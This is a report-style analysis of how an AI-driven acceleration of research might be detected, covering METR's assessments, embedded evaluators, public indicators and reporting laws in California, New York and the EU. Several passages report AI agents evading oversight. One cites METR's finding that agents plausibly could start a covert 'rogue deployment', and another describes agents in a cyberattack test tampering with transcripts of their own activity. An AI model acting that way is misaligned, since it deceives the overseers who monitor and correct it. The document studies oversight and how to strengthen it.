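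For this study, METR tested the companies' most capable internal models and could read their chains of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before acting. It also obtained non-public information about how the companies used the models. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which a group of agents runs on its own without humans knowing (*Progress Report*, 2026).

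Each company first received a private report on its own models and could then approve which non-public evidence METR used in the public version, as Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report* describes. METR said that the companies withheld nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions that the report identifies.

METR's spring study examined four companies over the same month and used their models directly, but it did not try to measure how fast their research was accelerating. Its autumn study examined acceleration in far more depth, but at only one company and mostly from records. A study of acceleration at all four companies over the same period would be much more useful than either for detecting a local explosion. But each company would have to trust METR with information that the other three would very much want.

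Results would also have to be published sooner. METR published the Frontier Risk Report on 19 May, nine weeks after the assessment period ended. That delay was acceptable for a pilot, but a nine-week-old comparison of four rapidly changing companies might be wrong about which one is ahead.

A company's legal right to remove material is a poor guide to how much it will remove. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under stricter terms than METR's November assessment, because Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review. Anthropic removed nothing, and METR made only minor changes in response to its comments. The review was also relatively lightweight, based solely on the company's internal risk report. The most likely reason for the difference is that evidence about why a company's research is getting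 faster could help a competitor catch up, while evidence about whether its models misbehave may embarrass it.

### Evaluators who stay

An embedded evaluator is an outside examiner who has standing access inside a company, rather than visiting for a single study. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed such evaluators in September 2026 as part of his call to slow down AI development, and committed Anthropic to accepting them. OpenAI promised a similar arrangement. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI also pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators in a voluntary agreement they signed at the White House that month.

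The terms of outside review were hard to negotiate. Reuters reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. In NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, Reuters cites a person familiar with the talks who said Anthropic then became more open to compromise.

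On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started to give a METR team access similar to an employee's. Six people received company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They could not access customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture. Anthropic also encouraged its employees to talk to the METR team as they would to colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

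Anthropic can't veto what this team publishes about risks, incidents and the company's practices. It can require redactions in narrowly defined categories, and METR may publicly dispute a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information. These terms are clearly better for readers than those of the November assessment, a separate project that began before this arrangement.

The new terms may still give the public little more evidence about acceleration. Anthropic cites information about computing power and training as examples of commercially sensitive material it can't share publicly, and the best measurements of an intelligence explosion consist largely of such information. If the permitted redactions cover these measurements, an embedded evaluator might see an acceleration almost at once but be unable to publish the evidence.

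METR is the only evaluator with this level of access. Anthropic plans three levels in all:

| Level | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| **Lowest** | Narrow investigations | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| **Middle** | More information | No approval needed; redactions that the evaluator can publicly dispute |
| **Highest** | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the middle level |

SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, has the lowest level of access and is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access afterwards. Anthropic is also working on an arrangement with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, and has held early discussions with Hugging Face.

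Reports published after Anthropic's announcement in mid-October still described OpenAI's commitment as only a promise. OpenAI has let outside examiners see sensitive records before, when METR investigated the Hugging Face attack there during the summer. But an embedded evaluator would have to notice something nobody had yet reported, whereas an investigation after an incident starts with a known event.

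*Frontier AI Auditing* (Miles Brundage and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common scale of four "AI Assurance Levels" for describing how much confidence an audit can provide. The lowest level covers audits of particular systems over a limited time, and the highest is continuous verification that should work even if the company is trying to deceive the auditors. METR's November assessment was unusually deep, but it would not have reached the highest level because it depended on records that Anthropic chose to supply. METR's embedded team has the continuity that level requires, but it would also need a way to confirm that it can see all of the internal systems.

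For detecting an intelligence explosion, continuous access may matter more than the depth of any single study. A team that sees the same figures every week can notice a change in the trend without first spending eleven weeks learning how the company records its data. It can also learn of a new model on the day the company starts using it internally. The disadvantage is that people who share an office with a company's staff for years may come to see its problems as the staff do.

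### Lessons from reactors and banks

UA.News reports that Anthropic compared its arrangement to banking supervision, in which regulators station permanent inspectors at the largest banks. Similarly, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps at least two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear power plant. They have offices on site, can walk around without an appointment, and watch staff operate and repair the reactor.

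These inspectors differ from METR's team mainly in whom they work for. A nuclear operator pays fees to the commission, which hires the inspectors and decides where to send them. Banks also pay for much of their own supervision but can't choose their examiners. In both industries, an inspector who annoys a company doesn't risk losing the job.

METR protects its independence differently, by relying on donations and accepting no payment for its risk assessments. However, METR's *Featured Research* acknowledges that companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access to their models and let it use them for free. Anthropic says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they examine or depend on it financially or operationally. But an organisation that studies frontier AI models can't do its work without access to them. A company could punish a critical examiner by not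 renewing that access, and NDTV reports that experts are concerned about Anthropic and OpenAI choosing their own reviewers.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who chooses the examiner | What outsiders can read | Who hears first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **METR's acceleration assessment** | METR's donors | Anthropic invited METR | Main conclusions and the evidence Anthropic left in | Anthropic |
| **Frontier Risk Report** | METR's donors; companies gave access | METR and the four companies, by agreement | Findings and the non-public evidence companies approved | Each company, about its own models |
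| **METR's embedded team** | METR's donors; Anthropic provides offices and computers | Anthropic | METR's findings, with narrow redactions | Probably Anthropic, which checks for redactions |
| **Nuclear resident inspectors** | Operators, through fees | The regulator | Most inspection reports, without security details | The regulator and the operator |
| **Bank examiners** | Largely banks, through fees | The regulator | Very little about any one bank | The regulator and the bank |

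The Nuclear Regulatory Commission publishes most inspection reports, so local residents and independent engineers can read what its inspectors found. Bank regulators, by contrast, keep their findings about individual banks confidential, partly because news of a problem could cause customers to withdraw their money.

The failure of Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023 shows the weakness of the banking approach. The Federal Reserve's own review found that the bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it collapsed, about three times as many as similar banks had. Examiners had noticed many of the problems, but their superiors had not made the bank fix them in time, and depositors did not know about the warnings. Confidential access to a company is therefore not enough if the people who receive the findings are slow to act.

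Anthropic's arrangement is better than banking supervision in one respect, because METR can publish its conclusions. However, a nuclear inspector who sees something dangerous can call an agency with the power to shut down the reactor. News reports on the terms of METR's embedded work at Anthropic describe what it may publish, but mention no official it should alert. If METR's team saw the pace of research double again within a few weeks, its clearest option would be to write a report, give Anthropic time to remove confidential details, and rely on someone with authority reading what remained.

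## What can universities and other researchers find out without company access?

METR could measure Anthropic's pace because Anthropic showed it internal records. Most other researchers have to work from what companies release, sell, build and publish. They can sometimes tell from this that a company has sped up, but usually many months later.

### What an index of released models can show

Epoch AI finds that the highest ECI score of any company has risen at a steady rate of about 14 points a year since September 2024. That rate didn't change in late 2025, when METR thinks Anthropic began to accelerate.

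One reason is that the trend follows only the best model in the world. Of the 13 models that set a record between September 2024 and June 2026, Anthropic made one, Claude Fable 5. If a company 5 points behind the leader started gaining 28 points a year while the leader gained 14, it would not affect the trend until it caught up, more than four months later.

Researchers can avoid this problem by following one company. On Epoch AI's index, Anthropic's best score rose from 126.5 in February 2024 to 146.9 in September 2025, about 13 points a year. It then rose to 162.5 with Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, about 22 points a year. That gives an acceleration factor of 1.7, close to METR's 1.9.

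However, Anthropic had released nothing better by 24 July, so the same calculation on that day would have given 1.5. The score for Fable 5 is uncertain by about 3 points either way, so the June factor could be anywhere from 1.4 to 2.1. An outsider could reasonably have suspected an acceleration that summer, but could not have concluded much more.

Outsiders were also slow to confirm the previous acceleration. On 23 December 2025, 15 months after the first reasoning models came out, Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, a series of short analyses, reported that progress had sped up. In Chan and colleagues' example of an intelligence explosion, progress is five times as fast by month 15. Someone watching for a change could have reported it earlier, but with fewer models as evidence.

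Whether researchers find an acceleration also depends on which test they use. Epoch AI examined four measures in April 2026, and all but one showed acceleration. The exception gives models no outside tools and only five attempts to submit working code. The other three rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where companies can train models against answers that a computer checks. Progress may have been slower in work that is harder to check, though the measure that showed no acceleration also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

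### The models that outsiders can't test

An index of released models leaves out any model that its developer hasn't released. In spring 2026, OpenAI's best public model was nearly 6 points ahead of Anthropic's on Epoch AI's index. But Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models before release, found OpenAI's new GPT-5.5 about as good as Anthropic's unreleased Mythos at carrying out a cyberattack, or slightly worse. The public scores were therefore wrong about which company was ahead, at least in cyberattack ability.

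Suppose a company's pace doubles in January, and the first model to benefit finishes training in April. The company uses it internally for three months, releases it in July, and releases two more models in September and November. One good model could be luck, so outsiders might need to see all three before they were confident, ten months after the change. Three months of internal use is a cautious assumption, because one of the models METR studied finished training in July and was still unreleased at the end of October.

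### Release dates, prices, chips and power

A company can release models more often without progressing faster if each model is a smaller improvement. Anthropic took 73 days to go from Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6, which scored 5 points higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and 42 days to go from 4.7 to 4.8, which scored less than 2 points higher. Companies also time their releases in response to one another. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists new flagship models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI within ten days.

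Prices are also hard to interpret. Fable 5.2 costs 20 per cent less to use than Fable 5.1. Anthropic may have made the model more efficient, as one would expect in an intelligence explosion, or it may have accepted a smaller profit because Google was charging about half as much for a rival model.

The combined revenue of AI companies can accelerate even when no single company's growth has sped up. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. But OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so the total grew faster as Anthropic's share increased. If one company has 90 per cent of sales and triples them every year, while another has 10 per cent and grows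 tenfold every year, total sales grow 3.7-fold in the first year and 6.9-fold in the third.

Chips and electricity are easier to count, but a software-driven explosion could happen on chips that a company already owns. Chip counts can also understate how much work AI systems could do. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Neither figure measures how much capacity a particular company uses for research.

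Outsiders can sometimes discover what people are trying to hide if a physical product leaves records in two places, but a better algorithm leaves no such records. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Epoch AI found this gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips.

The gap between the leading company and its followers is the most direct public evidence that an acceleration is local. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, whose score OpenAI had passed a little over four months earlier. Researchers should measure this gap in points as well as months. A four-month lag is about 5 points if the leader gains 14 points a year, but about 9 if it gains 28.

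The delays below are rough estimates for a company that doubles its pace and releases its models on the schedule described above.

| Public trace | When a local explosion might show | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|
| **One company's benchmark scores** | After about 10 months | A lucky jump; a bigger training run |
| **Gap between leader and followers** | After about 10 months | Followers run short of chips |
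| **Release intervals** | After 8 to 10 months | Competition; smaller improvements |
| **Prices** | From about 6 months, or never | Lower profits; cheaper chips |
| **Hiring and headcount** | Perhaps after a year, and hiring may rise first | Funding; a change of strategy |
| **Data-centre size and power** | Possibly never | More customers |
| **Published computing spending** | In the next accounts, if spending changes | More customers; dearer chips |

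Outsiders can learn more when a company repeatedly publishes the same internal figure, because they can check the trend even though only the company can provide the data. In its second report on research acceleration, OpenAI stated that its median researcher used $2,400 worth of coding agents a day in October 2026, up 62 per cent from September. At that rate, use would double about every six weeks. Epoch AI had earlier estimated from OpenAI's figures that spending was doubling roughly every month.

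### Can AI agents answer unpublished research questions?

Researchers can also test directly whether AI agents can do AI research. For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The papers were not yet public, so the agents couldn't find the answers online. The human researchers who wrote the papers had spent months on the same questions, and they graded the agents' results.

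One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how well people can control them. The other was how to detect when a model for tabular data receives data unlike its training data. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for AI use, and additional credits for chips.

The authors rejected both of the agents' papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. The agents handled all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments and repairs to crashed machines, and started with ideas similar to the authors' own. But they tested these ideas on small or artificial datasets, dropped the most ambitious ones within ten hours, and spent less than half of their AI budget. AI reviewers pointed out many of the problems that the human experts later found, but the agents responded mostly by adding caveats.

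A second test of the data question, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, produced similar failures. That agent spent its whole budget in just over two days.

Earlier claims that AI can do research often relied on papers passing anonymous peer review. This is weak evidence, because when NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of decisions. A developer can also submit many papers and report only the ones accepted. If a poor paper has a 10 per cent chance of acceptance, a developer who submits 20 of them has an 88 per cent chance of getting at least one accepted.

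Kirgis and colleagues studied only two research questions, and their graders knew that AI had written the papers. They also disclose that some of their core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. They could not test Fable 5 properly because Anthropic had deliberately limited its ability to do frontier AI research. If Anthropic's staff use a version without those limits, public tests understate what AI can do inside the company.

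The result doesn't contradict METR's finding that AI sped up Anthropic's research, because researchers there still used AI mostly as an assistant. The Claude agents that did well in Anthropic's supervision project had a score to improve, whereas the agents in this experiment had to decide what would count as a good answer. Kirgis and colleagues don't know how much of frontier AI development is like their task. If most of it is improving measurable scores, an intelligence explosion could begin before agents can write a good paper.

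### Experiments on what limits research

Estimates of *r* remain too uncertain to show whether an explosion would sustain itself. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill argue that researchers have learned most of what they can from existing data and should run experiments instead.

One proposal is to give researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and see how much each group improves AI software. For example, 60 teams could spend three months on the same problem, half of them with ten times as many chips as the rest. If both groups made similar progress, a shortage of chips would be unlikely to stop an intelligence explosion. If the teams with more chips did far better, adding millions of AI systems doing research without adding chips might achieve little.

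A second set of experiments would test whether methods that work in small training runs also work in large ones. If they usually do, AI researchers could make most of their discoveries with little compute. The third proposal is to measure how much progress comes from better data, by training models with old and new algorithms on old and new datasets and comparing all four combinations. If data explained most of the gains, Ho and Whitfill would think a software-driven explosion less likely.

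University researchers could do the small versions, but checking a method at frontier scale requires a frontier training run, which very few organisations can afford. A company could run the experiment with random budgets fairly easily, since it already divides chips among its teams. OpenAI's restrictions in August 2026 moved chips from one group of models to others, and with the right data, economists could study how the affected teams' output changed.

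One reader of the proposal doubted that the experiments were feasible or would add much to existing machine-learning research. The reader would rather study the tasks that AI has to take over and what prevents it from doing them, such as difficulty learning from few examples. Kirgis and colleagues' experiment is closer to the reader's approach. Both approaches are useful because the agents' poor judgement and a shortage of chips could each hold back an intelligence explosion.

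### What academics can add to company data

Economists and survey researchers can improve the questions that companies ask their staff. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40 per cent of their team's headcount. If a team would swap ten people without agents for six with them, and output is proportional to headcount, the agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. This is much less than the fourfold gain Anthropic's staff reported when asked directly. OpenAI's question is still hypothetical, but people answer it by comparing agents with headcount, whose value they know.

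Forecasts are most useful when people write them down before seeing the results. Before their experiment, Kirgis and colleagues surveyed twelve collaborators, whose median estimate was a 30 per cent chance that an agent's paper would earn at least a weak acceptance. Nine of the eleven who answered a question about engineering expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. They were wrong, which gave them a reason to take AI's engineering ability more seriously, even though both papers failed.

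Academics can also repeat one another's experiments as long as the models remain available. Anthropic promises to keep Fable 5.2 available until at least 9 November 2027. A study that takes a year to publish could therefore appear just when other researchers can no longer repeat it.

The International AI Safety Report, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, brings together more than 100 experts to summarise research for governments. It gives officials a common starting point and shows them where experts disagree. But it relies largely on published evidence, so it can't make up for what companies keep secret, and a yearly report would be too slow to warn of an intelligence explosion.

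### Obstacles, and what might remove them

Companies have published less about how they build their models since about 2023, when OpenAI left the size and training compute of GPT-4 out of its technical report. They can also be selective about what they include in their reports. In July 2026, OpenAI advertised that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped to train a smaller model and saved researchers several weeks, but Kirgis and colleagues found no mention of this in the 81-page system card.

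OpenAI wants the law to require public reporting. Governments could also require companies to give approved researchers access to data. The European Union's Digital Services Act already does this for very large online platforms and search engines, and since October 2025 researchers have been able to apply for non-public data. The Act requires access for research on the risks those services pose to society, so it would not give researchers access to an AI company's research records.

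Computing power is a harder problem. Britain's Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer that opened fully in 2025, has 5,448 advanced AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that in the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped AI chips with the computing power of about 2 million Nvidia H100s, several hundred times that of Isambard-AI. Public computers the size of Isambard-AI are enough for small experiments but not for repeating a frontier training run. The United States began a pilot of its National AI Research Resource in 2024, partly with computing power and services donated by AI companies.

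Some useful research is much cheaper. At Kirgis and colleagues' budget, making three attempts at each of ten research questions would cost $90,000 in AI use, plus the cost of chips. Finding experts willing to spend days grading each paper might be harder.

Researchers also need access to the right models. Kirgis and colleagues were still trying to get Fable 5 or Mythos 5 for further work on AI research. Anthropic offers Mythos 5.2 to organisations that pass its cybersecurity or life sciences checks and to some business customers, but a university group studying the automation of AI research doesn't clearly fit any of these categories. A dedicated programme could give such groups supervised access to the same version that the company's researchers use.

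Testing a model for weaknesses can also break a company's terms of use. In 2024, hundreds of researchers signed an open letter asking companies not to suspend or sue people who test models in good faith. Legal protection would help researchers find dangerous behaviour in public models, but it would do little to help them detect an acceleration inside a company, because it wouldn't give them access to unreleased models or internal records.

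Many of the academics best able to interpret company data now work for the companies. Hashim (2026) notes in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* that the economists Chad Jones, Anton Korinek and Alex Imas joined the Anthropic Institute or Google DeepMind. The median salary for American professors of economics, philosophy or political science is between $80,000 and $124,000, and an entry-level research economist at Anthropic earns nearly three times as much. Hashim thinks access may be even more tempting than money. These economists can probably learn more about AI research from inside the companies, but their move leaves fewer independent researchers to check the companies' conclusions.

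A secondment could give a researcher access to a company without a permanent move. A university or public funder would pay an economist's salary for six months inside the company, and the economist would return with an agreed right to publish. METR's embedded team at Anthropic works in a similar way, but it belongs to one organisation. Secondments would let people from several universities examine the same data. People who expected to return to a university would also have less reason to please the company.

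Independent funding can make outside researchers less dependent on AI companies, but not fully independent. Epoch AI raised more than $10 million in 2025, according to its *2025 impact report* (2026). This suggests that outside research groups can attract substantial support. Public funders could also pay for the AI use that METR now gets free from companies, but a company could still decide who gets access to its unreleased models.

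## What must companies tell governments?

In November 2026, Anthropic announced in a filing to go public that it had met its threshold for accelerated research. Securities law requires companies to tell investors about major risks before selling them shares, but a company that stayed private would have no such duty. AI laws in California, New York and the European Union require developers to report certain dangers and accidents, but none requires them to report that their research has sped up.

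The table compares these laws with a bill before Congress and a presidential order that is no longer in force. American rules on frontier AI mostly apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

| | Covered developer | Trigger | Recipient | Deadline | Internal use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **California, SB 53** | Anyone training a model above 10²⁶ operations; some duties only if revenue exceeds $500 million | Assessments of catastrophic risk; critical safety incidents | Office of Emergency Services | Every three months or another reasonable schedule; 15 days for incidents | Covered, through summaries |
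| **New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027)** | As in California, if the model has a link to New York | As in California | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Every three months; 72 hours for incidents | Covered, through summaries |
| **EU, AI Act and Code of Practice** | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | Placing a model on the market; serious incidents | AI Office of the European Commission | Before release; days for incidents | Disputed |
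| **US, Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (bill)** | Developers of advanced AI | A request from officials; release | Department of Energy | On request | Covered on paper, without a penalty |
| **US, Executive Order 14110 (revoked)** | Companies training, or planning to train, a model above 10²⁶ operations | Training plans; safety tests | Department of Commerce | Ongoing | Covered from the planning of a model |

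### California's summaries

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, requires reporting on internal deployment more directly than the other laws do. Every three months, a large frontier developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from using its own models internally.

"Catastrophic risk" here covers only cases where the company foresees a model contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things: give expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; commit a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or escape the control of its developer or user.

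Suppose a company calculates that AI has doubled the pace of its research. Faster research is not on that list, but the company might mention it anyway, because people who can't keep up with their AI systems are more likely to lose control of them. Or it might decide that its safeguards are adequate and send a summary that leaves out the pace of research. Either summary would probably comply with the law.

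Officials would also find it hard to check what they received. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, note that companies have to send only summaries, without the underlying test results or methods, and that the law includes no independent way to verify the summaries. A summary can omit a lot. For example, the public version of Anthropic's August risk report left out the company's doubts about its own estimate.

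The law also lets a company propose "another reasonable schedule" instead of reporting every three months. Even quarterly summaries could reach officials late. In Chan and colleagues' example of an intelligence explosion, the pace of progress doubles between months nine and ten. A company reporting every three months would send one summary just before the doubling and the next at the end of month 12. Officials would then have about five months before progress was ten times as fast as at the start, compared with seven if the company had warned them at once.

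The duty to send summaries applies only to developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A company that sold nothing and was funded by investors could train a frontier model, use it only for research, and never have to send California a summary. This is a serious gap for detecting a local explosion, since such a company would also produce few of the public traces that outsiders rely on.

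Large developers must publish a safety framework and comply with it. If a company promised in its framework to warn the state when its research doubled in speed, it would be legally required to give that warning, but nobody can make it include the promise. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.002 per cent of annual revenue for a company with revenue of $50 billion.

SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about compliance with the framework. It exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable at the time. Estimates of acceleration are so imprecise that a company could probably defend a claim that it was just below almost any threshold.

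### Would an incident report reveal it?

Every frontier developer in California, whatever its revenue, must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

The law lists four kinds of incident, three of which require actual harm. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

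It is unclear whether the Hugging Face attack would meet this definition. Chan and colleagues report that the agents tried to tamper with transcripts of their own activity, which looks like an attempt to deceive the people monitoring them. The cybersecurity test they were taking was not meant to provoke deception. A company's lawyers could still argue that the attack had not materially raised the risk of a catastrophe.

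Research could also accelerate without any incident. If agents do exactly what researchers ask and the research goes three times as fast, the company has no incident to report.

SB 53 doesn't specify any figures that companies must report about their research. This is surprising because the California Legislature's findings described a need to "track the frontier of artificial intelligence research" and called for mandatory, standardised and objective reporting.

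The summaries of internal risk are the reports most likely to mention an acceleration, but it is also unclear how a warning in one would reach anyone outside the Office of Emergency Services. SB 53 expressly allows officials to pass incident reports and employees' warnings to the governor, the state legislature and the federal government. It has no such provision for the summaries, and it requires the office to restrict them to staff with a specific need to know.

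### New York's deadlines and Illinois' audits

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Legislators replaced much of its original text with text from California's law. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) explains that the earlier version applied only to models that had also cost more than $100 million to train, while the final version uses California's definition. New York also copied the requirement to summarize risks from internal use, so a company could leave an acceleration out of its summaries for the same reasons as in California.

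Companies will have to report incidents faster, within 72 hours. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, a law firm's summary, notes that each report must state whether the incident was associated with internal use. California also requires this disclosure, which would at least let officials count the incidents that happen before a model's release.

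New York will also make large developers register with the new office before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, and renew the registration every two years. California has no such register, so its officials have to work out which companies the state's law covers. But as Kwon and Casper observe, a register of companies doesn't show which systems they run internally or what those systems can do. The RAISE Act also covers only models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York, so it might not cover a model that a company built and used entirely in Texas and never released.

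The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* ends with a section on rulemaking authority. If this authority is broad enough, New York might be able to specify what the summaries must contain without passing another law. That could be the quickest way to get standard measurements into an American reporting system.

Illinois' SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028. An auditor with access to a company's records could check claims that officials in California and New York have to take on trust. However, a year is a long time between audits. If an auditor finished an audit in month nine of Chan and colleagues' example, just before the pace of progress doubled, the next would end in month 21, about four months after progress had become ten times as fast.

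In 2025, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee amended SB 53 to require annual third-party audits, starting in 2030 to give the young AI auditing industry time to grow. The final law instead requires large developers to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and safeguards.

As introduced in 2025, California's SB 813 would have let the state designate private organisations to certify AI models, and another California bill, AB 1405, would have created a public system for enrolling AI auditors. More and better auditors would help, but an auditor who checks a company's safety procedures has no particular reason to calculate how fast its research is progressing unless the audit requires it.

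### Does the EU's law cover a model that stays inside the company?

The European Union's AI Act grew out of product-safety law, so most of its duties begin when a company places a product on the market or puts it into service. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, calls it an open question whether these duties apply to models that only the developer's own staff use.

There is a good argument that the EU AI Act applies to AI that a company uses only internally. Under the Act, a company can put an AI system into service by supplying it for its "own use in the Union". A company has arguably done this if engineers in its Paris office can use an unreleased research agent. The European Commission's guidelines also list a model used for internal processes among their examples of placing a model on the market.

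The Act distinguishes a model from a system, which is a model combined with other software so that people can use it. A model counts as placed on the market once its developer builds it into a system that goes into service. Most internal research models would meet this condition, since they need tools and access to the company's code to do much research.

A company could try to rely on two exceptions. The first covers AI that it develops and uses solely for scientific research and development. Pistillo argues that this exception is narrow, because the Act treats research aimed at products separately. A model built to study how neural networks work internally might qualify, but one that helps a company make better use of its chips would not, and that kind of work could speed up AI progress.

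The boundary is less clear for basic research. Pistillo looks to the EU's chemicals regulation, where scale and purpose help to separate scientific research from product development. But neither test is reliable, because some pure science is enormous, such as the Large Hadron Collider, and a learning method that researchers study out of curiosity may become the basis of their company's next product.

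The second exception covers research, testing and development before a system goes into service. Pistillo interprets it as ending when internal deployment begins. This seems the better interpretation, because otherwise a company could call a system unfinished indefinitely while thousands of employees relied on it. A company might still avoid the Act by keeping both the system and its output away from staff in Europe, depending on how regulators and courts interpret "in the Union".

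### The European report that comes closest

The EU's Code of Practice contains the most useful questions about automated research. CSET describes the Code as a voluntary tool that helps companies comply with the AI Act. The Code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (European Commission, 2025) applies to general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning the most capable ones, whose failures could cause large-scale harm.

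Companies that sign this chapter have to consider whether a model could automate AI research and development. In a Model Report, they also describe how they have used the model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models, and outline how they plan to develop the model further over the next six months, including with the help of other AI systems.

An official who compared several of these reports could see AI taking over more of a company's research. But the parts of the Code that Pistillo quotes ask for descriptions, and a company could truthfully write "we use the model extensively for coding and experiments" whether its pace of research had risen by 10 per cent or doubled.

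The reports may also arrive late. BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, another law firm's guide, explains that a company must give the AI Office a Model Report before placing a model on the market. For a model that stays inside the company, Kwon and Casper expect officials to receive mainly a high-level description of its safety procedures. The timing of the report depends on whether internal use legally counts as placing a model on the market. If it does, a signatory would owe a report before its European staff began to use the model. Otherwise, it could wait until release, which may be months later.

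Signatories must also update a report if they have reasonable grounds to believe that changes have materially undermined their case that the model is safe. Giving a model more tools or computing power could be such a change, but the company decides whether it is.

The Commission's powers to enforce the rules on general-purpose models took effect in August 2026, and it sent out information requests that month. Requests can be more useful than routine reports because officials can ask for exact figures that the Code doesn't mention. For example, they could ask every company what share of its chips ran AI systems for its own researchers in each of the past twelve months. But officials have to know which companies to ask and what to ask for.

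### Why internal research is hard to write into law

Kwon and Casper examined the rules in California, New York and the EU, along with the federal bill, and found three gaps in how they deal with internal deployment. One is unclear scope. California and New York require companies to review their safeguards before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither defines the word, which could refer to the number of users, the hours of use, or how much the company depends on the results.

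Rules that assume a finished product leave another gap. A released model usually has a version number and customers who want it to stay the same, but a company can change an internal model every day. Kwon and Casper imagine a system that a company assesses in January, then trains further and connects to new tools throughout February. By March its abilities may be very different, although the company considered each change too small to report. Ten changes that each make research 5 per cent faster would together make it 63 per cent faster.

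The third gap is that a regulator may be unable to find out whether a company has a duty to report. It may need to know how much computing power the company used, what its systems can do and how its staff use them. The company has this information, and the regulator may have no power to demand it before showing that the law applies. With a released model, customers, journalists and researchers might at least notice a problem.

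Kwon and Casper suggest that legal duties could begin when an internal system does consequential work that the company relies on, has access to sensitive infrastructure or runs with reduced safeguards. These criteria would cover the right systems, but officials would depend on the company to describe them honestly. A threshold based on the total computing power used to run a system internally would be easier to verify, but it would sometimes catch the wrong company. A company running a million unproductive agents might exceed it, while one with a much more efficient model stayed below it.

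Chan and colleagues find similar gaps in the existing rules. They would apply stronger duties to companies whose AI systems are at the frontier of research ability or exceed some meaningful level of it, including companies with too little revenue to fall under California's quarterly duty. They also raise the possibility of independent bodies evaluating systems before internal deployment, so that officials would know about a model before it began to speed up research.

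### What Washington used to require

The United States briefly had a federal reporting duty that began even earlier. In October 2023 President Biden issued Executive Order 14110, which imposed the duty under the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law. Any company using more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model, or intending to, had to tell the Department of Commerce about its plans, its security measures, who held the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), and the results of certain safety tests. Anyone who owned a very large computing cluster had to report it too.

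In September 2024 the department proposed requiring companies to notify it each quarter if they had done such work or planned to within six months, and to answer any follow-up questions within 30 days. The rule never took effect. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

The order would not by itself have required a company to report an acceleration, because it mainly covered large training runs, and a company might improve its algorithms rapidly without starting a bigger run. However, the department could have asked about the pace of research in its follow-up questions. Pistillo notes that Biden's National Security Memorandum of October 2024 also told the department to focus on testing models for several abilities, including the ability to automate the development of other models. In late 2024, the federal government was therefore better placed to learn of an acceleration than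 it was two years later.

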